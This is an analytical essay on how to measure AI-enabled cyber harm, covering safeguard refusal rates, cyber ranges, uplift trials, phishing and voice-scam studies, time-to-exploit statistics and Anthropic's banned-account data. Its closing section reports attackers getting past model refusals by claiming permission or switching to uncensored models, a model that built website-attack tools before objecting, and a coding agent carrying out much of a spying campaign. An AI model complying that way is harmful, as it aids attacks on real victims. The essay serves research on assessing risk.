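The safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests block many requests. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, which used prompts designed to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A high refusal rate protects less than it seems to if people can keep asking. If each rewording had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, at least one of ten rewordings would succeed 59 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, and an account that keeps asking may attract attention and lose access. A long intrusion also needs the model to comply with many requests. Multiplying the share of requests that get through by the success rate on Zero Energy therefore does not give the success rate of a criminal with a subscription.

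Scores also depend on the software around the model, which lets it run commands, take notes and recover from mistakes. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. The gap between it and the other models closed when the firm added a cheap piece of supporting software (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). So a ranking of models tested without such software can badly understate what a weaker, freely available model would do with it.

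Real intruders also need to avoid detection, which is where the newest models have improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how that model and the older GPT-5.6 Sol performed on sets of single tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, against 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 against 85 on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, it scored 52 against 51. A model can complete AISI's ranges without being good at hiding, because nobody there is trying to detect it. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas the same model beat Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, every time. These results do not contradict each other, because the two evaluators used different targets and Zero Energy had the gaps described above. They do suggest that regulators should define "hardened" before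 using the term in a regulation.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Benchmarks have different scales and ceilings, and there are so many that anyone can pick the one that suits their argument. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen of them into one index and plotted the models' scores against their release dates. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some skeptics had based their claim that the two models were equally good partly on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

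The index mostly measures exploit development, which means making use of a flaw that someone has already found. Epoch AI was much less sure about models' ability to find flaws, because every benchmark of that skill had become too easy to distinguish the best models, so it looked at public reports of flaws instead. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, just as Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also gave them up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from the bigger budget.

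One small case suggests that the budget is the explanation. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had searched its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so a large gain was unlikely to show up there. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Both reduce the time people spend checking.

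The seven-month figure measures the pace of progress on tests, and there is no fixed rate for converting that progress into losses. Only one benchmark in the collection was explicitly about defense. The surge of reported flaws in April and May may even have prevented harm, since companies can fix what they find, but the index would have risen by the same amount if the surge had caused harm.

### Trials with people

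Trials in cybersecurity have found little uplift so far. Aguirre and colleagues' randomized trial found mostly insignificant uplift for complete attacks. An earlier study at Meta, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan and colleagues, 2024), had 62 volunteers, half of them experienced hackers, attack practice targets first without a model and then with Meta's Llama 3. It found no statistically significant uplift either. That design is weaker than random assignment because people may do better the second time just from practice.

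Both studies used models that are now old, and both measured how well a person works with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, needed only an objective. If a novice could get it to work on a real target, the novice's skill would barely matter, and the uplift ratio would be enormous, because almost no novice could break into a network like Zero Energy alone. Nobody has published a trial that tests this. As Zorz points out, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

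Early users' reports from the spring pointed the other way. Companies that tried Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 found that the models worked best alongside experienced security researchers who could guide them and discard false findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put its false alarm rate at about 30 percent. These are anecdotes from companies with products to sell, and they predate GPT-6 Astra. If they still hold, the models mainly help people who are already good at attacking. Palo Alto's chief product officer made this point when he said attackers would not face the same learning curve.

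The biology trials are more informative because researchers have run them both on computers and in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on written and computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available.

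*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

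That interval includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a true doubling in the share who completed the sequence. The result still suggests that an effect as large as the fourfold one on the computer tasks is unlikely for laboratory work, at least with models from mid-2025. The written test measured whether people knew the right answers, but laboratory work also requires them to keep cells alive, and knowledge was apparently not what held these novices back.

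Biological attacks are so rare that neither kind of biology trial can be checked against actual harm. Cybercrime does cause harm that trial results could be compared with, but no one has yet made that comparison. The people in these trials are also not criminals. They work for a few hours or weeks, do not expect a payout or fear arrest, and cannot hire someone else to do the parts they find difficult.

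### Phishing, chat and voice scams

Experiments on deception come closer to measuring harm to victims because they test whether real people fall for a message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers emails containing a link. Some got a generic message, some got one that human experts had tailored to them, and others got one that AI had researched and written, with or without a person's corrections.

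| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic message | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, corrected by a person | 56% |

Each percentage is based on about 25 people, so it could be off by nearly 20 points in either direction. The exact tie between AI and the experts is therefore partly luck, but the gap between tailored and generic messages is too large to be explained by luck. A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, by Heiding and other colleagues, found that 30 to 44 percent of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4, while 69 to 79 percent clicked on emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules. Models seem to have caught up quickly, although the two experiments used different messages and volunteers.

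The uplift here depends almost entirely on the comparison. It is 1 (54/54) against experts and 4.5 (54/12) against the generic message. A spy agency that already employs good writers would save money and time but would not fool a larger share of its targets. A criminal who used to send everyone the same email might do far better, if too few clicks were what held him back. For a click to lead to a loss, the victim must still type in a working password, and the criminal must turn the access into money before someone notices.

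Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment on the scripted chat that makes up most of the work in scam compounds. Volunteers chatted for a week with a partner who was either a person or an AI model, without knowing which. At the end, 46 percent complied with a request from the AI, and 18 percent complied with one from a human operator. Volunteers also trusted the AI more. This is one of the few tests in which a model clearly beat people at a task criminals pay for, but it covered only building trust, not extracting money.

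The evidence on AI voices does not show whether people lose more money to a cloned voice than to a human impersonator with a good story, a comparison that an estimate of harm would need. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged that a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time, but the experiment did not involve a scam. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024), AI callers completed 36 percent of the simulated scams, but the researchers played the victims themselves and acted credulous.

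### The 2025 critique, and the case for early warning

In February 2025, before most of these results, two Cisco researchers argued that this whole approach measured the wrong thing. Their paper, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025), starts from a standard risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad it will be. A benchmark identifies the hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. Frequency also depends on whether criminals adopt the tool, and they are more likely to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people, is easy to use and gets past defenses. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not attack before.

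Their main example is phishing. Studies had shown that models write good phishing emails, yet neither the FBI nor an industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a surge after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The industry group saw a sudden drop in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If losing free addresses cut phishing that sharply, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing a model's emails are would not measure how well the model could help those scammers.

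To try its method on a case of its own, the paper put 100 realistic technical questions from an imagined attacker to three leading models of the time. The models answered at least 90 percent of them and got between 33 and 55 percent right. The paper rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up techniques that attackers already knew and did little for complete beginners. The scores alone might have suggested a higher risk. This rating is the weak part of the paper, because it rests on judgments about each factor rather than data on adoption or losses. Someone who judged the factors differently could reach a different rating with the same method.

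Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the strongest objection to their argument, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will take up, and a change in cost or technology can suddenly make a neglected one useful. On this view, broad testing gives warning before the harm appears, while waiting for adoption data leaves no time to prepare. They answer that researchers cannot test and defend against everything, so researchers need some way to choose. That is true, but it concedes much of the objection, because it helps decide which abilities to test first and gives little reason to avoid testing before harm appears.

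Rapid progress since then has strengthened the reply. Their three models could about half the time answer an attacker's questions, and less than two years later a model that was given a one-line objective took over a defended network. They had said that cheap automation of whole stages of an attack would change their assessment.

It is harder to say whether the warning has proved right. In September 2026, after months of record numbers of software patches, nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, officials were still waiting for a rise in exploitation to match the flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted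 attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These statements can all be true, because criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and organizations that have heard a lot about AI may be more likely to report its use.

If the rise is real, it came roughly five months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, which would be a useful lead time. But the attackers were using cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, along with hacking software originally built for security testers. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The tests that drew the most attention in 2026 instead measured the ability to build new exploits and do original research against strong defenses. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a security practitioner's commentary, Sanabria (2026)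 plausibly suggests that criminals still make enough money from years-old flaws that they don't need to find new ones. He adds that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges.

An early-warning test for that kind of crime would be less dramatic than Zero Energy. It would combine the best publicly downloadable model with attack software already in circulation, and run them against an ordinary, badly maintained network where one tired person monitors the alerts.

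## Speed of exploitation as a measure

Time-to-exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Unlike laboratory tests, which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit, it measures how soon real attackers do so. The best-known version is the Zero Day Clock, a website that the security executive Sergej Epp and others launched in March 2026. At that time it showed the average interval falling from 2.3 years for flaws from 2018 to 1.6 days for flaws from 2026. A good part of this fall comes from the Clock's counting method, which makes it weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that attackers have become more dangerous.

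### Which dates to subtract

Most published figures rely on two public lists. The CVE list gives each known flaw a number, and the date of its entry often serves as a proxy for the date of disclosure. The KEV catalog, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

In a hypothetical case, a software maker releases a patch for a flaw on 1 March, and an attacker first exploits the flaw on 6 March. Its CVE entry appears on 11 March. On 13 March a researcher publishes a proof of concept, which is code showing that the flaw can be exploited, and on 20 March CISA adds the flaw to its catalog.

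| Start | End | Time-to-exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | First attack | 5 days |
| CVE entry | First attack | −5 days |
| CVE entry | Proof of concept | 2 days |
| CVE entry | KEV listing | 9 days |
| Patch | KEV listing | 19 days |

Measured from its CVE entry, this flaw counts as a zero-day, although customers had a patch five days before the attack. Jericho (2026) says such cases are frequent in *Zero Day Clock*, the main published critique of the Clock. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the free lists, but the objection is sound because CVE entries do not record when a flaw became public. One entry numbered for 1999 covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that had been public since 1983.

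Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v6* examined 473 exploited flaws from 2019. For more than 80 percent of them, the patch came out at about the same time as the CVE entry, so measuring from either date usually gives a similar result. The choice of end date matters more, because over half of the flaws already had public exploit code when the CVE entry was published. The most common sequence of events occurred in only 16 percent of cases.

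Zero Day Clock originally stopped its count at the first working exploit, including proofs of concept on the code-sharing site GitHub. It now stops only at confirmed exploitation. In March, Jericho found both definitions on the Clock's website at once.

### Averages below zero

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, has a series on the average time from patch to exploitation that goes back as far as the Clock's. The average was 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It then fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the negative average to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists.

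An average of −7 days can combine very different attacks. If attackers exploit seven flaws 13 days before the patch and three flaws 7 days after it, the mean is −7 days. If one of the seven early attacks had gone unnoticed for 200 days instead of 13, the mean would drop to about −26 days only because defenders took longer to notice it. For flaws that attackers exploit after the patch, a lower number does mean quicker attackers, but an average that mixes the two kinds of flaw can't separate fast attackers from slow detection.

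AI can explain only a small part of the decline in Mandiant's average. The average had already fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, two years before any model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Counts of zero-days have risen much less than the falling average might suggest. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which they describe as a trend toward stabilization. Other counts differ widely. For 2024, Jericho found 320 on the Clock and 89 in VulnDB. The Clock includes every flaw that attackers had exploited by the end of the day its entry appeared, so it would include the invented flaw above. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) points out that neither the KEV catalog nor the CVE program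 records whether a flaw was a zero-day, so people who use those lists have to infer it from dates. Even a careful count can rise because defenders have become better at spotting zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* raises this possibility about Mandiant's finding that 97 of 138 exploited flaws from 2023 were zero-days.

### Similar data, different trends

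The security company VulnCheck keeps a much longer list of exploited flaws than CISA's. The Clock takes 74 percent of its exploitation dates from that list, according to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, but VulnCheck's own *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is far less alarming. Another security company, Rapid7, measures something different in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026).

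| Series | Interval | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to first exploitation | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks | Mean −1 day (2024), −7 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE entry to first sign of exploitation | Grouped by year of CVE number | Median 0.5 days (2024), 0 (2025); mean 53, then 21 |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry to first evidence of exploitation | Grouped by when the evidence appeared | Median 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
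| Rapid7 | CVE entry to KEV listing | Severe flaws published in the same year | Median 8.5 days (2024), 5 (2025); mean 61, then 28.5 |

The Clock and VulnCheck both count roughly 260 flaws for 2025 that attackers exploited by the day the CVE entry appeared, but they report different percentages because they divide by different totals. The Clock reports 54 percent of 483, the number of flaws with 2025 CVE numbers that attackers had exploited by May 2026. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's review of 2025, reports 29 percent of 884, the number of flaws of any age whose exploitation first came to light that year. Of those 884 flaws, 111 were more than four years old.

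VulnCheck's median fell by a third in 2026, which also looks like a sign of faster attackers until one looks at the whole distribution:

| Time from CVE entry to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or exploited earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
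| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days barely changed, from 38 to 39 percent. The median fell because a smaller share of the flaws were very old. A large increase in new flaws could lower the median in this way even if attackers worked no faster, since more of the flaws available to them would be young. The number of new CVE entries was 45 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months.

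Rapid7's interval ends when CISA lists the flaw, so it would shrink if CISA's staff worked faster, even if attackers did not. Rapid7 also reports that the number of exploited severe flaws grew twentyfold, from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025. The Clock lists 450 exploited flaws for 2022. Its rules are looser, but a gap that large suggests that Rapid7's early data are incomplete and that much of the growth comes from better record-keeping.

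### Incomplete follow-up

Suppose that attackers exploit half of all exploited flaws 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 400 days. Flaws from several years ago will show the true average:

(10 + 400) / 2 = 205 days

Average time-to-exploit can appear to fall even when attackers have not changed, because slower attacks on recently disclosed flaws have not happened yet. Suppose the average is 200 days for an older group of flaws, but only 10 days so far for flaws disclosed 100 days ago. A chart of the two groups would show time-to-exploit falling by 95 percent. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring.

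Zero Day Clock's list of limitations mentions that recent flaws have not had time to show long intervals, but the effect is larger than a reader of the chart would guess. Its *Methodology* gives yearly figures from an audit on 11 May 2026, when no flaw disclosed that year could have had an interval longer than about 130 days. The median for 2018 was 771 days, which no flaw disclosed after March 2024 could yet have reached. The row for 2026 also rested on just 44 flaws, and its mean was unstable, at 1.6 days in March, 2.4 days in May and −23 hours in August.

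The August figure comes from a security vendor's post, *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026). Incomplete follow-up in recent years can make a positive average look negative. If attackers exploit half of the flaws 2 days before disclosure and half 400 days after it, the true average is 199 days. But a hundred days after disclosure, the average appears to be −2, because the later attacks haven't happened yet. Gerlach acknowledges the incomplete follow-up but wrongly argues that it can only pull the average toward zero. Gerlach is right that some attacks came before disclosure, but some also did in 2018, when the Clock classed 19 percent of its flaws as zero-days.

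The early years have the opposite error, with intervals that are too long. Hardly anyone kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018, and CISA's catalog opened only in November 2021. If attackers exploited a flaw on the day of its disclosure, 1 July 2018, but no list recorded this until CISA's catalog opened, the flaw would show an interval of more than 1,200 days. The Clock uses the date of public exploit code for some older flaws to reduce this problem, but then the early and late years have different end events. The long early intervals make the chart's line steeper, as do the intervals that are too short in the late years.

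The number of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure is less affected by this problem, since those attacks have already happened. Multiplying the Clock's yearly totals by its zero-day rates gives about 150 such flaws in both 2021 and 2022, 210 in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 260 in 2025. The recorded number therefore did rise until 2024, then stopped rising. The rise is hard to interpret, because VulnCheck links much of the growth in exploited flaws from 2024 to security companies that began large-scale assignment of CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins, the add-ons for a popular website system.

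Other methods handle the missing data better. GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, a page that compares several lists, leaves out flaws published before 3 November 2021 when it calculates the time to listing, which removes the false delays created by the founding of the catalogs. For recent flaws, analysts can count the attacks within 31 days of disclosure and compare only groups that have had the full 31 days. In the example with attacks after 10 and 400 days, the old and new groups would then look identical, as they should. VulnCheck used this method and found about 200 flaws for the first half of 2026, against comparison figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Some evidence of early attacks surfaces late, so the latest figure may still rise.

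Survival analysis uses more of the data. It follows every flaw for as long as anyone has observed it, and at each age t it estimates the chance of exploitation from the flaws that are still under observation and not yet exploited:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to age t

Here n is the number of flaws still at risk at a given age, d is the number that attackers first exploit at that age, and S(t) is the share that remain unexploited. The calculation has to include flaws that nobody has exploited. The Clock excludes them, and they are about 98.5 percent of flaws published since 2018.

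### First attacks and slow patches

Time-to-exploit ends at the first known attack, which may be the only one for months. Of the 473 exploited flaws in Cyentia Institute's study, attackers used only 6 percent to target more than one in 100 organizations. A flaw that a spy agency uses against three ministries can have the same time-to-exploit as one that a gang uses against thousands of companies.

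How much the interval matters also depends on how fast organizations patch. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) measures this for flaws in the KEV catalog, using scans of more than 13,000 organizations. In 2025 organizations fully fixed 26 percent of the KEV flaws found on their systems, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon attributes the decline mostly to the number of KEV flaws to fix, which rose from 11 to 16 at the median organization. The number of cases that organizations fixed before CISA listed the flaw rose from 48.9 million in 2024 to 63.7 million in 2025, but their share of the total fell from 17 to 12 percent.

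A second set of figures in the report, covering more than a billion detection records, follows each case over time. After 7 days, between 60 and 70 percent of cases were still open in every year studied. After 28 days, 35 percent were open in 2025, and about 9 percent seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. These figures allow a rough estimate of what faster exploitation does, if one assumes that the patch comes out on the day the scanner first detects the flaw:

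| First attack | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|
| 28 days after the patch | 35% |
| 7 days after the patch | about 65% |
| Day of the patch | 100% |
| 30 days before the patch | 100% |

Cutting the interval between a patch and the first attack from 28 days to 7 gives attackers fewer than twice as many targets. Moving the first attack from the day of the patch to a month earlier adds no targets, although it gives attackers longer to exploit them. So harm need not grow in proportion to speed. The number of exposed systems changes least when the interval is around or below zero, which is where the Clock's most dramatic recent movements have been.

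Most of the flaws that criminals use continually are old. A listing in the KEV catalog does not show whether attacks on a flaw continued, as Verizon points out, but its partner detected exploitation in the previous year of 991 of the 1,526 flaws listed in February 2026. Nearly half of those 991 were attacked almost constantly, on 96 percent of days on average. Of these constantly attacked flaws, 80 percent had entered the CVE list before 2024, which left about two years to patch them. Detected activity includes failed attempts, so these figures don't give the share of losses that old flaws cause, but they do show that faster exploitation of new flaws leaves a lot of exploitation unchanged.

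### When speed would matter

The argument for watching time-to-exploit is that organizations seem unable to patch much faster than they do. The number of break-ins through software flaws is roughly

break-ins = flaws exploited × exposed systems per flaw × share of those systems that attackers break into

Faster exploits raise the second quantity, by at most a factor of about three if the first attack moves from day 28 to day 0. Cheaper exploits could raise the other two by much more. Attackers ignore nearly all published flaws, presumably because most are not worth the work. If a model can write an exploit for a few dollars, a flaw in an obscure product with 500 users may become worth attacking, and a gang can try the exploit on all 500. Verizon's model of which flaws attackers return to assumes that they can work on only a limited number at once, and Verizon cautions that AI could change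 this.

Public exploit code also makes attacks easier, and older evidence on its effects partly supports the argument. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that, among exploited flaws, those with published code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as those without it. When the code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. But researchers and criminals both prefer flaws in widely used software, and this shared preference could account for much of the difference. Mandiant found no consistent relationship in its 2023 data between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks.

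Up to June 2026, there was little sign that attackers were exploiting a larger share of flaws. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE entries fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent. VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help and confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Exploitation can begin years after disclosure, so the 1.4 and 1.3 percent figures may rise.

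The signs were more worrying in the second half of the year. In July the Australian Signals Directorate warned of a large-scale campaign against the systems that run websites, the category that already accounted for a third of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which exploited known weaknesses. We would expect large numbers of attacks on neglected systems if exploits took less effort to produce. But neither warning establishes that exploits had become faster or that AI increased the number of victims, and criminals ran mass campaigns against websites long before they had AI.

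CISA has already responded to the speed of exploitation with directive BOD 26-04, which recommends fixing some flaws within three days, for example when attackers are already exploiting them and can automate the attack. Verizon's data suggest this will be hard, since well over half of KEV cases were still open after a week in every year on record. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* estimates that most enterprises need about five months to halve their open exposure, which is a broader measure than Verizon's.

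### Counting the systems attackers reach first

A measure closer to harm would compare attackers and defenders on the same systems:

pre-patch compromise rate = systems compromised before their owners patched / systems exposed at disclosure

In a hypothetical case, two flaws each affect 10,000 servers. Spies exploit the first flaw 30 days before its patch and get into 20 servers. A ransomware gang starts exploiting the second flaw 20 days after its patch and gets into 3,000. Time-to-exploit makes the first flaw look far worse, but its compromise rate is 0.2 percent, compared with 30 percent for the second. Reports should give the number of compromised servers alongside the rate, because a low rate for a very common product can still mean many victims.

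*The Broken Physics of Remediation*, from Qualys, the company that supplied Verizon's billion records, tracked 52 flaws with complete exploitation timelines and found that for 88 percent of them, organizations patched more slowly than attackers exploited. Qualys chose flaws that were already notorious, so the percentage for ordinary flaws is probably lower. The comparison uses only dates and does not count the systems that attackers entered.

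When nobody can count compromised systems, the time until attackers have targeted one in 100 organizations would be more useful than the time to the first attack. Analysts could calculate it from the kind of data the Cyentia Institute used. They should report zero-days separately, since customers have no patch to install.

Measuring the compromise rate takes a lot of work because someone has to inspect systems after their owners have patched them. A patch fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher describes spies who stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days, despite reboots and cleanup, while many organizations keep logs for only 90 days. The rate would therefore miss many espionage cases. It should work better for ransomware, where the gang eventually reveals itself to the victim.

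## Records of attackers using AI

The most direct evidence of criminals using AI comes from the logs of the companies that run the models. These logs often show whether an attacker used AI, which the date of an attack doesn't. Security firms have added logs that attackers exposed by accident, and others collect published cases into lists. Most of this evidence points to more AI use in 2026, with AI doing more of the work. It is hard to say how much more, because the records would probably have grown even if attackers had changed nothing.

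### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, selected the 832 from a larger group that the company investigated and banned in that period, choosing accounts with enough detail to show what the user had been doing.

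The researchers summarized the activity on each account and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. The catalog has 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. The account holders used AI for all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations in total.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Malware was the most common request, from 560 accounts (67 percent), and 65 percent wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used AI for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. That is roughly the skill that AISI's Zero Energy range tests best, so the most striking test result of 2026 concerns a use of AI that was rare among these accounts. But the study ended in March 2026, before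 any model had completed one of AISI's simulated company networks.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat that the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. What users wanted also shifted, with searches for accounts inside a victim's network becoming 8.9 percent more common and phishing 8.6 percent less common.

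Nearly all of the accounts rated "medium or higher" were medium. Verizon analyzed 793 of Anthropic's banned accounts, from a period one month shorter, and reports that under 1 percent were rated high or critical. Verizon also describes the rating a little differently, listing the number of times that Anthropic's detectors flagged the account as one of the inputs. A rating that counts flags will rise when the detectors improve.

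### Why the score adds its parts

Security specialists traditionally multiply:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

If any factor is zero, the attack does no damage and the risk is zero. Anthropic's score adds its parts instead, because the company wants to notice cases where one part is missing or unknown. Guru and colleagues give the examples of a user who writes working malware but has no known victim, and an inexperienced user who accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplication would score both at zero, although Anthropic has good reason to look at them.

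The two methods can rank the same accounts in opposite orders. In this invented example each part runs from 0 to 1, the parts have equal weight, and both results are rescaled to 100:

| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact so far | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware writer with no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Fraudster with several victims | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 12 |

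Addition ranks the malware writer first, which suits a company deciding whom to investigate. Estimating losses requires something closer to multiplication, because an attack that never happens causes no losses. Guru and colleagues write that the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". So the rise from 33 to 56 percent means that Anthropic found the average banned account more worrying, not that more attacks worked.

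The score captures risk that simpler measures, such as a count of techniques, miss. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a state-sponsored spying campaign in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, carried out much of the attack itself. The campaign broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts because its software let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

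### Mostly familiar techniques

Verizon examined whether AI was helping criminals use unusual techniques or only making common ones easier. The median account in its data was used to seek help with 15 techniques, and a few were used to seek help with 40 or 50. Verizon then counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each technique, and the median was 55. Under 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

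This fits the earlier finding that the weaknesses exploited in AI-assisted attacks on British organizations were not new. But as Verizon notes, ATT&CK lists only known techniques, so a completely new one could not have appeared in the results, however often criminals used it. The method can also miss new ways of combining ordinary techniques, and the spying campaign was novel in this way.

Verizon's report also compares AI use with actual break-ins. Phishing made up 44 percent of the break-in techniques these accounts wanted help with, and exploiting software flaws made up 32 percent. If AI made phishing much more effective, phishing should start a growing share of breaches, but its share has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not fool more employees, though criminals may be having more success against individuals, whom its data do not cover.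 The data would not include the Ohio scam, for example.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

Programs such as Claude Code keep a log of prompts on the user's computer. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyzes logs that he and his colleagues at Talos, Cisco's security research group, took from attackers' machines. The attackers had accidentally exposed these machines online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some attackers used AI to write malicious software, some to run larger criminal operations, and many to look for software flaws, including flaws that companies pay people to report.

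Unlike a list of bans, the logs record what happened when a model refused. Most users got past refusals simply by claiming they had permission, and Talos found no sophisticated tricks. One user switched from a model that refused to an uncensored version, which did the task. Another model objected to a customer's tools for knocking websites offline, but only after it had built them. Because these logs come from users whom the safeguards had failed to stop, we can't use them to estimate how often safeguards fail overall. They do show that misuse can continue after a refusal or a ban.

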